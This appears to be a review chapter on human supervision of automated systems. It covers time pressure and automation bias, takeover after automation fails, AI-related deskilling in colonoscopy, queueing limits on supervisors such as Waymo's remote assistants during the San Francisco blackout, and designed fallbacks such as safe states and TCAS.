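Asking people to think before they see the advice works only if they have time to think. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to decide whether a city should accept a company's offer to settle a water pollution case. Participants read seven documents of mixed quality and wrote an essay defending their decision. They had 10 or 30 minutes and could use an AI chatbot in the first third of that time, in the last third, throughout, or never. The essays earned points mainly for valid arguments, with extra points for citing documents and judging their trustworthiness.

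| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had the chatbot from the start did best when given 10 minutes, but those who began without it did best when given 30. This reversal is well supported statistically, though most of the differences between individual groups are not. Late access was significantly worse than access from the start with 10 minutes, while no two groups differed significantly in essay score with 30 minutes.

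In the short session, people with late access had about three minutes with the chatbot, and 38% of them had trouble using it effectively. A luggage screener can look at a suitcase for a few seconds and still have time to consider an aid's advice. People can't do the same with seven documents in under seven minutes, so looking at the material before consulting the aid, which protected the screeners, produced the worst essays here.

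Among participants given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout scored 2.03 out of 7 for recalling the documents' main ideas, while those who never had it scored 2.99. A supervisor who starts from an AI summary may therefore have less knowledge to check later advice against. The experiment provides little evidence about how well people catch errors, because the chatbot did not misrepresent the documents in the researchers' own tests.

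### Do explanations help?

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, tested whether showing an aid's reasoning helps people judge its advice under time pressure. Participants assigned uninhabited vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice, with either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. Those who saw more of the aid's reasoning made better use of its advice and found the system easier to use, but time pressure still lowered their accuracy. Explanations therefore seem worth providing even when time is short, but they don't make up for having less time, since people also have to read them.

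Letting operators choose how much explanation they see does not seem to help either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that this choice made operators no more accurate than a fixed level did. Swaroop's participants also received an explanation with every recommendation, in the form of a single intermediate symptom that they could easily verify. Those under time pressure still followed bad advice more often.

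### Experts under a countdown

Much of this evidence comes from students and online volunteers. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a 10-second countdown. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, analyse the same 560 AI-aided estimates, so the two papers describe one experiment.

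They measured reliance by how far an expert moved towards the AI's figure:

reliance = |final − own| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

Average reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure. An expert who first estimated 20%, saw the AI's estimate of 40% and settled on 30% has a reliance of 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. The 2024 paper gives nearly the same averages, 0.49 and 0.55.

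Some of that rise may not be reliance. The experts made their own estimate two weeks before the final one, and people rarely repeat an estimate exactly. If hurried estimates vary more, the formula will count the extra variation as reliance even when the AI had no influence.

Wrong AI estimates misled experts equally often with and without the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the proportion of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone sided with a wrong AI estimate, 19 times with the countdown and 19 without. In another 29 cases, an expert who had been wrong alone was right after seeing the AI's estimate.

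The average error was 27.8 percentage points in the 19 cases under time pressure and 19.4 in those without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But the errors varied so widely that the difference of about 8 points has a standard error of roughly 6, so chance could easily have produced it.

Across all images, the countdown raised the experts' average error by 1.7 points when they worked alone and by 0.5 points when they had the AI. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. Pathologists normally make this estimate with a brief look, so ten seconds may not have put them under much pressure.

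Salatino and colleagues gave 36 military cadets and officers, acting as drone operators, a tighter limit of 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack. In some blocks, an AI system gave advice after they had read the scenario. Afterwards they rated how responsible they felt, from −100 to 100. The average rating was 69.1 with the AI and 75.2 without it. It was 70.8 with 4 seconds and 73.3 with 15. These drops are small on a 200-point scale, but they may still matter, because students in Skitka's study made more errors when they felt that the aid let them offload responsibility.

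Salatino and colleagues expected hurried participants to rely too much on the AI. They report no effect of either the AI or the time limit on how often participants attacked, but they don't compare responses to good and bad advice, so their results can't show whether participants relied on the AI too much.

### Handing over more of the work

People can also respond to time pressure by delegating more work to automation. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people plan missile strikes and tightened the timing towards the end of the mission. The planners then used the automation significantly more often, though their way of solving the problem did not change significantly. *Offloading Score* (2026) similarly reports that users of AI tools who had less time delegated more of the task and reused more of the output with little modification.

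Neither result shows that hurried people let more errors through. Only a test that plants errors in the output could show that.

### Why the results differ

An aid's reliability matters mainly in comparison with how well the person could do the task alone, which depends on the task's difficulty. Following a 95% reliable aid is worthwhile if the targets are hard to see, but following an 85% reliable one may not be if the person can do about as well without it. The time limit matters too, because a person with almost no time has little choice but to accept the advice, while someone with five seconds may still try to do the whole task and do it badly.

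Experiments that test the same people with and without time pressure, as the pathology experiment did, may understate its effect. In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues switched timers on and off for the same 159 participants. When the advice came first, participants followed 51% of the bad advice without a timer and 56% with one, a difference that was not statistically significant. They kept up the faster pace after the timer was gone, much as the students in 2010 kept following their aid. Control room staff who are rushed in busy hours may likewise keep checking hurriedly in quiet ones.

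In most of these experiments, the aid was equally reliable whether or not people were hurried. In a control room, though, the emergency that makes people hurry may also be one the aid's designers did not foresee. Suppose the aid from the earlier calculation is right 95% of the time on ordinary nights but only 50% of the time in such an emergency. A rushed person who follows it 90% of the time would then be right 52% of the time, while an equally rushed person who ignored it would be right 70% of the time.

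## How well can a person who was only watching take over?

When an automated aid fails, or its user stops trusting it, the user has to do the work. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people respond more slowly and less well when they have to take over a task that automation was performing. Suppose the load-frequency controllers on the Swiss night shift shut down, and the balancing specialist has to hold the grid at 50 hertz by ordering changes in production. The specialist may not know which reserves are already running. They may know where to look but need several minutes to work out what is happening. Or they may understand the situation but be out of practice at balancing a grid by hand.

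Each of these causes would leave a different trace in the data.

| Cause | What the data would show | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not knowing the current state | Wrong answers about the system just before the failure, and first actions that don't fit the situation | Supplying the missing facts |
| Needing time to rebuild that knowledge | A poor start, then performance as good as that of someone who had worked by hand throughout | Earlier warning |
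| Lost skill | Poor performance that continues once the person has the facts and has had time to absorb them | Practice |

A single measure, such as the time until the first correct decision, can't separate them, because all three would lengthen it. The speed of the first reaction is also a poor guide to how soon the person has the system under stable control, since a driver can grab the wheel at once and still weave across the lane.

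How much a person knows at the moment of takeover depends partly on what they were doing beforehand. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, found that drivers who were doing other things had worse situation awareness with either adaptive cruise control or highly automated driving than when driving manually. But drivers using cruise control still have to attend to the road, while drivers in highly automated cars can look away.

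### Two takeover experiments

Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, to help with it, and then the expert system failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that people had switched from actively working out decisions to passively taking them in. Their results point to the first two causes in the table, though decision time alone can't show which mattered more.

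Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, came closer to testing skill. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, a student had to diagnose it and order the right repair, then control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took. One group always worked without an aid. The second group had an aid that only diagnosed the fault, the third had one that also listed what to do, and the fourth had one that did everything once the student confirmed.

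The session had five blocks of 40 minutes. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the three groups had their aids in between. The aids were right about every fault except one, near the end of the fourth block.

| With the aid | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and advice | Diagnosis, advice and action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds to order the correct repair | 28.3 | 28.5 | 20.9 |
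| Seconds that oxygen was out of range | 142.5 | 137.6 | 103.1 |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

The most automated aid therefore gave the best routine results. Without the aids, students in all three groups still diagnosed faults as accurately as in the first block, and faster. The most automated aid showed a disadvantage only in oxygen control. The group that had used it had become slightly worse at this since the first block, while the other two groups had become considerably better. Manzey and colleagues call this evidence weak, and they had to combine the other two groups to test the difference.

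The aid was absent from the start of the last block, so nobody had to pick up a half-finished task. The most likely explanation is therefore a lack of practice. For two hours, the group with the most automated aid had done hardly any manual control, while the others had controlled the affected part during each repair. Much of this group's poorer performance thus reflected missed improvement rather than lost skill. The students may have stayed good at diagnosis because they kept practising it. Even with an aid, they opened an average of 93.5% of the readings needed to check its diagnoses.

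Students did not always take in the readings they opened. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Those who followed it spent less time on each reading than those who caught the error. So a person can have all the evidence on the screen and still not know the current state, and a log of which displays they opened would not reveal this.

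### Does more automation make failures worse?

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the general claim that the more of a task a machine does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation (DOA).

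The meta-analysis used Kendall's tau to measure how consistently each outcome rose or fell as automation increased. Tau is +1 if the outcome rises with every step up in automation and −1 if it falls with every step. A fall in workload is an improvement, unlike a fall in performance or awareness.

| As automation increases | Experiments | Average tau |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
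| Performance after taking over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

The first three results were statistically significant, and the fourth was borderline. On average, then, both sides of the trade-off appeared, but the benefit was more consistent than the cost.

These figures measure how regular the effects were, not how large. Few of the experiments had reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly. Suppose people take over less well with the most automated of three aids and equally well with the other two. More automation then goes with worse takeover in two of the three pairs, and the third pair is tied, so tau is −2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or −0.82, whether the difference is large or tiny. The weak result from the life-support experiment entered the meta-analysis with this value.

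People seemed to take over much less well once automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. Among the six experiments that crossed that line, tau for takeover was −0.90, but only two of the six measured takeover, and both came from Manzey's group. An experiment on pilots by Sarter and Schroeder, as described by Manzey and colleagues, gives some separate support. One aid identified the kind of ice forming on an aircraft, and another also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right and did harm when they were wrong, but the aid that recommended a response did more harm. That harm came from following bad advice, though, rather than from being slow to take over.

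Lorenz and others found the opposite pattern in an experiment. People who had used the most automated aid, which acted on its own unless they vetoed the action, coped better after it failed completely. They had apparently spent more time checking its diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues caution that the fixed veto period changed the time pressure and that practice effects were strong.

Even if the trade-off is real, more automation can still be better. In the life-support experiment, the most automated aid kept oxygen in range for about 39 seconds longer per block than the least automated one. If a failure of the most automated aid kept oxygen out of range for an extra ten minutes, that aid would still be the better choice unless it failed in more than about one block in 16. For a nuclear plant or a power grid, where one bad takeover could outweigh years of small gains, the break-even failure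 rate would be far lower.

### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Most participants in the pooled experiments were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same trade-off among licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear plant. The crews followed procedures on a computerised system, using a manual version and three degrees of automation. A valve failed to close during a test of the plant's pressure relief system. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, although it had been predicted to fall. Neither workload nor the crews' handling of the failure changed as predicted. In a 2018 exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued for learning from realistic simulators instead of relying on "models of questionable predictive value".

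Wickens and colleagues replied that the claim concerns failures of the automation, but it was the valve that had failed. A working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, so a proper test would have the procedure system stop working or suggest a wrong step. This is a serious objection, although the crews did have to take over in a sense, since the automated procedure could not continue past the stuck valve. Because it stopped where the problem was, taking over was easier than it would be from a system that gave a false picture of the situation.

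Wickens and colleagues also objected that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether better routine performance came with worse performance during failures. They doubted the awareness measure, which asked operators which readings had been important rather than what the readings were. They also noted that operators rated themselves as more out of the loop as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight and later suggested that the ratings might reflect unfamiliarity with a new system.

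The last objection in the reply was that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding data from two more scenarios, which by their calculation gave the analysis a 94% chance of detecting an effect. They still found no effect on response time or task performance. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that automating procedures does not make licensed crews worse at handling a plant fault. It is still unclear how the same crews would cope if the automation misled them.

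### Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

A two-hour experiment can't show whether skills built over years fade, but hospitals have begun to provide evidence. During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors are commonly judged by their detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

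Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in roughly the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the effect. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

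However, the comparison had no group of doctors who went without AI throughout, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation, trends over time and a different mix of patients as possible causes. In one large change, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second.

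The detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that doctors had achieved before they began using AI. The gap is not statistically significant after adjustment, but it casts some doubt on the idea that lost skill explains the whole fall. Different patients or a heavier workload would lower the rate both with and without AI, whereas one would expect AI to make up for at least some lost skill. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that these rates may simply have returned to a more normal level. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

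A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

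| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases, but the trial is not precise enough to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

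The two results may also be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided rate fell, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. An earlier experiment found that doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI, which could explain a temporary effect. If they carry that habit into examinations without AI, they will find less even though they can still search properly. That would be a change in attention rather than a loss of skill, and it would need a different remedy.

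In longer studies, doctors also gain experience, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI. Pedersen and colleagues discuss three years of data from Okumura and others, in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal, but it could also reflect the doctors' added experience.

### Practice, alternation and partial automation

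The Polish doctors still worked regularly without AI, which is the obvious way to avoid losing a skill. Their centres switched AI on or off according to the date, and 47% of the examinations counted in the second period took place without it. If the fall in detection was real and AI caused it, doing nearly half the work without AI did not prevent it. Occasional manual shifts in a control room may therefore not be enough to preserve operators' skills, particularly if operators carry over habits from automated shifts.

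Practising with an aid doesn't seem to teach people to manage without it either. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found clearly more polyps while they had AI. After it was removed, their detection rate, adjusted for differences between patients, was no better than before they had used it. Several did only a few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest lasting benefit.

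There is somewhat better evidence for leaving part of the task to the person. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared full automation of a weapons task with a version in which the computer found and identified the target and the pilot decided whether to fire. People responded faster on a separate monitoring task when the pilot kept that decision. But the study measured alertness while the automation was working, not how well people took over.

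It is harder to judge whether a middle level of automation is best. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested a range of levels in a simulated control task, and the 2014 meta-analysis gave its takeover results a tau of almost zero. That could mean the level made no difference, but it could equally mean takeover was best in the middle, because tau measures only a steady rise or fall, and a rise followed by a fall would cancel out.

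Keeping the person involved had drawbacks in the life-support experiment. Students who made the repairs themselves took about eight seconds longer to order each one than those whose aid made the repairs for them. They also let the oxygen stay out of range for longer, but they were the ones who had improved when they had to work alone.

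## When is there too little time for a person to decide?

A supervisor can prevent harm only if the available time covers every step between the first sign of trouble and the system's response:

time until harm > time to notice + understand + decide + act + time for the system to respond

Suppose a line on the Swiss grid overloads during the night shift. Automatic protection will disconnect it after 300 seconds, which will shift its load onto lines that can't carry it.

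| Step | Seconds |
| --- | --- |
| The specialist notices the overload | 40 |
| Works out the cause | 90 |
| Chooses a redispatch order | 45 |
| Rings the power plant | 30 |
| The plant changes its output | 120 |
| Total | 325 |

The order takes effect 25 seconds too late, although the specialist did nothing wrong. An alarm that cut the time to notice from 40 seconds to 5 would reduce the total to 290 seconds. Software that sent the order directly would save most of the phone call, but neither change would make the plant respond faster.

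A total of 290 seconds still leaves too little margin because it is an average. If the total varies along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, the specialist will be too late about 43% of the time. To be in time in 95% of cases, they would need about 389 seconds. The time needed to understand the situation probably varies most, especially for someone who was only watching and has to rebuild their knowledge of it.

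### One person, many systems

A person who supervises several systems may be busy with one when another needs help. The number of robots one person can operate is called the fan-out, which Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, relate to how long a robot stays active and how long each interaction takes. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from this version:

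fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a system performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to restore it to acceptable performance. If a drone can fly alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the fan-out, or the number of drones one operator can handle, is 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6. While one drone flies alone, the operator has time to give each of the other five its 2 minutes.

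With six drones, though, the operator would be busy every minute, and the drones would have to need help strictly in turn. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add the time a drone spends waiting for attention:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits 3 minutes, the fan-out drops to 10 ÷ (2 + 3) + 1 = 3. Three drones would then take up only 6 minutes of the operator's time in every 15. Three is a cautious limit, since a drone can wait in a queue without using the operator's time. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the limit here would be four drones, which would keep the operator busy 67% of the time if none had to wait.

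In an experiment to measure real waiting times, 12 people supervised four simulated drones on missions against air defences. Most participants had military or flying experience. They had to change the drones' plans 7 times in one half-hour session and 13 times in another.

Participants took an average of 81.5 seconds to deal with a drone that needed help. A drone waited 35.0 seconds if the participant was busy with another one, but 263.7 seconds if the participant was free and hadn't noticed that it needed help. These figures suggest that a supervisor can leave a system waiting for a long time without being overworked, though they don't transfer directly to real missions because the simulation ran several times faster than real time.

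Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the software gave. One version pointed out busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain.

Everyone in that experiment supervised four drones, so it couldn't show whether performance collapses at the predicted number. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, reports an experiment that varied the number of missiles people supervised. Participants performed worse and had poorer situation awareness with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether the pace was slow or fast. This is good evidence that a limit exists, but it doesn't confirm the formula.

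### Why waits grow so quickly

Requests for help don't arrive at even intervals. In the simplest model of a queue, they arrive at random, one person handles them one at a time, and the handling time varies randomly around an average. If load is the share of time the person is busy, a new request finds load ÷ (1 − load) requests ahead of it on average. So

mean wait = load ÷ (1 − load) × average handling time

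If each request takes two minutes to handle, the mean wait is 2 minutes when the person is busy 50% of the time and 18 minutes when they are busy 90% of the time. A busier person has less spare time to clear a backlog. The formula behind these figures overestimates the wait when one person supervises only a few systems, because a system that is already waiting makes no new requests.

Sharing a queue helps a great deal, as the same model shows for ten people who can each take any request:

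| Load on each person | Mean wait with one person | Mean wait with ten people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 minutes | 1 second |
| 70% | 4 minutes 40 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 80 seconds |

This works because random bursts of requests rarely occupy all ten people at once. It doesn't help when one event causes many systems to send requests at the same time. Ten people who need two minutes per request can handle five requests a minute. If six arrive every minute, the backlog grows by one a minute, and after an hour a new request will wait about 12 minutes.

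### Remote assistants for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have tested this arrangement on public roads. When a car needs help deciding how to proceed, it sends a question to a remote assistant, who might confirm that a junction is clear or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software still does the driving. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. Each assistant takes requests one at a time from any car, within the types of request they are certified to handle, rather than watching a fixed group of vehicles.

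Early in 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Aurora (2026), about their remote assistance. Waymo replied that a car gets advice within "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the software resolves most questions before an assistant answers. If each request took 30 seconds and each car made one about every half hour, 43 cars would keep one assistant busy 70% of the time. The real load is unknown. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene.

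The Senate report also criticises delays in the connection. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The extra tenth of a second makes little difference when a person needs several seconds to read and answer a question. It would matter if assistants were steering around pedestrians, but Waymo says its cars handle collision avoidance themselves. Delay matters more for Tesla, which told Markey that its staff can, as a last resort, drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

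A quick answer can also be wrong. According to the Senate report, a federal investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The companies had told Markey that their software would reject unsafe advice.

#### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent an assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the surge in requests created a backlog.

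Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that lights had begun to fail around noon without causing its cars notable trouble, but that requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 p.m. Some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Over 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

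The backlog also affected people who were trying to get stalled cars moved. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 31 calls from emergency dispatchers to Waymo's hotline, totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes. One staff member spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. The city can't say how much of the disruption came from unanswered requests and how much from the blackout itself.

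Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The queueing model supports his view. Each request was reasonable on its own, but the cars all faced the same dark signals, and the number of assistants did not rise with the number of questions. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the drone experiment, said the outage showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

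One remedy is to limit the number of cars that can send requests for help. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about traffic lights that are out, so that it can respond sooner.

### Reaching a safe state without a person

If a person can't answer in time, the system can enter what engineers call a safe state, in which waiting does little harm. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, says that a truck that gets no answer from an assistant will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. The assistant then has minutes to solve the problem, rather than the seconds available at full speed.

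What counts as safe depends on the surroundings. A stationary car on a quiet street is usually a nuisance at worst, but many cars waiting at junctions can block traffic across a city. Some of the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco blocked others, as Stanford CIS points out, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. Gasgoo's *Pony.ai's James Peng* (2026) describes a more graded design, in which a faulty robotaxi pulls over if it can and stops in its lane only after an extreme failure.

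Nuclear power plants apply the same idea more strictly. Automatic systems shut down the reactor and start emergency cooling, and safety analysts have to show that these systems can control an accident for a set period even if the operators do nothing. Analysts call this assumption "giving no credit for operator action". The period is conventionally 30 minutes in Britain and Germany, while an American standard sets minimum times that depend on the type of event.

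The rule gives operators time to diagnose the fault and read the procedures, though they can still act early. It also means a slow response won't by itself cause a disaster, but it offers less protection against a wrong action. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators who misunderstood the state of the reactor cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically.

### Acting unless someone objects

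In some dangerous situations, a system has no safe state in which to wait for a person's decision, so a designer may let it act unless a person vetoes the action in time. This makes sense if acting late would usually do more harm than acting wrongly. The veto is useful only if the person can notice the proposed action, understand it and decide in the time allowed. Operators of the Patriot air-defence system had about 15 seconds to veto a launch in its automatic mode. Cummings and colleagues considered this too short to sort out false targets and identify friendly aircraft.

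When one person supervises several systems, the veto period for an action can run out before they look at it. Suppose each proposed action takes ten seconds to review on average, and the veto period is 30 seconds. In the simple queueing model, if the person is busy half the time, about 18% of actions will wait more than 20 seconds, leaving less than ten for the review. If the person is busy 80% of the time, about 54% will. The log would show that a human had the chance to object to every action, although many would have gone ahead with hardly any review.

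One version of the drone software gave participants 30 seconds to veto the arming and firing of weapons. Predicted fan-out fell by 36% even in this version, which had the smallest drop of the four. The software handled the routine actions, but participants still had to notice when a plan needed changing.

### Commands and limits set in advance

Designers can also settle in advance what a system may do or what a person must do. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) contrasts two ways of keeping an aircraft within safe limits of flight. On the Airbus A320, pilots can override the limits only by turning off certain flight control computers. The MD-11 and Boeing 777 have softer limits that the crew can override. Hard limits protect against a panicked or mistaken pilot, while soft ones let the crew exceed a limit in an emergency when that is the least bad option.

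When two airliners are at risk of colliding, the pilots have no time to work out a better manoeuvre than the one already prepared by the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). TCAS estimates how soon the aircraft will come dangerously close and first warns the pilots about the other aircraft. If the danger continues, it issues a command to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. The units on the two aircraft exchange signals so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. Pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves and should begin to respond within five seconds.

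#### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were converging at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both while also guiding a delayed flight from a second workstation. A colleague was on a break, and maintenance had disabled the main phone lines and part of the system that warns controllers of conflicts. The controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend about 43 seconds before the collision.

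Seven seconds after that instruction began, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated the instruction without knowing what TCAS had commanded. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have missed each other. But the rules and manuals of the time were unclear about whether TCAS or the controller took priority, so it is too simple to say that the Tupolev's crew should have trusted TCAS. The crew had 36 seconds from the TCAS command to resolve a contradiction that regulators and airlines had left unresolved for years. Under current international rules, pilots must follow a TCAS command even if a controller contradicts it, and controllers must not interfere with the manoeuvre.

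### Deciding before the emergency

All these arrangements move human judgement to an earlier stage, when people don't yet know what the emergency will look like. The National Research Council argues that no designer can foresee every possibility in a complex environment, so operators' experience will still be needed. Bainbridge makes a similar argument about the tasks designers leave to operators.

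The objection is strongest when an operator has both better information than the designer and enough time to use it. A crew with 20 seconds may know more about its own situation than the engineers did, but it can do little more with that knowledge than choose which instruction to obey. The engineers had years to compare possible rules and test them in simulations. They could also learn from failures, and after the Überlingen collision they changed TCAS to reverse its commands more reliably when one crew moved the wrong way.

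Designers have to keep revising such decisions as conditions change. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and says they worked well in smaller power cuts. They caused trouble once hundreds of cars were in the blackout area. A plan to halt many AI agents could run into the same problem if a person has to decide on each agent separately.

People can also make some decisions after the design stage but before the last few seconds. Waymo can now mark a whole region as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send at dark signals. If staff do the marking, one person can spend several minutes on a decision that would otherwise reach the assistants as hundreds of separate requests. Someone still has to recognise the blackout before the queue builds up. In San Francisco, about five hours passed between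 the first dark signals and the surge in requests.

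## Does situation awareness predict how well people supervise?

To get ahead of the backlog in San Francisco, Waymo's staff would have had to notice the dark signals, realise that a blackout was spreading and foresee the surge in requests. Those are the three levels of situation awareness. Researchers have measured awareness and performance separately, and the link between them is weaker and less consistent than one might expect.

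### How researchers measure awareness

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 earlier reviews and counted 38 tools for measuring awareness. Some use questions that have right answers. Others use people's ratings of themselves, observers' ratings, or physical signs such as eye movements.

The best-known tool is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed. The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks participants about the situation. A test for the redispatch specialist on the Swiss night shift might include these questions:

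| Level | Question | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceiving | How heavily loaded is the northern line? | 90% of its capacity |
| Understanding | Why is it carrying so much? | Its neighbour is out for maintenance |
| Projecting | When will it overload if nobody acts? | Around five o'clock |

Because the screens go blank at random times, participants can't look up the answers or prepare for the questions. Moens and colleagues recommend at least two or three freezes per scenario, of no more than two minutes each. However, a real power grid can't be frozen, and a question about the northern line may prompt the participant to watch that line more closely once the simulation resumes.

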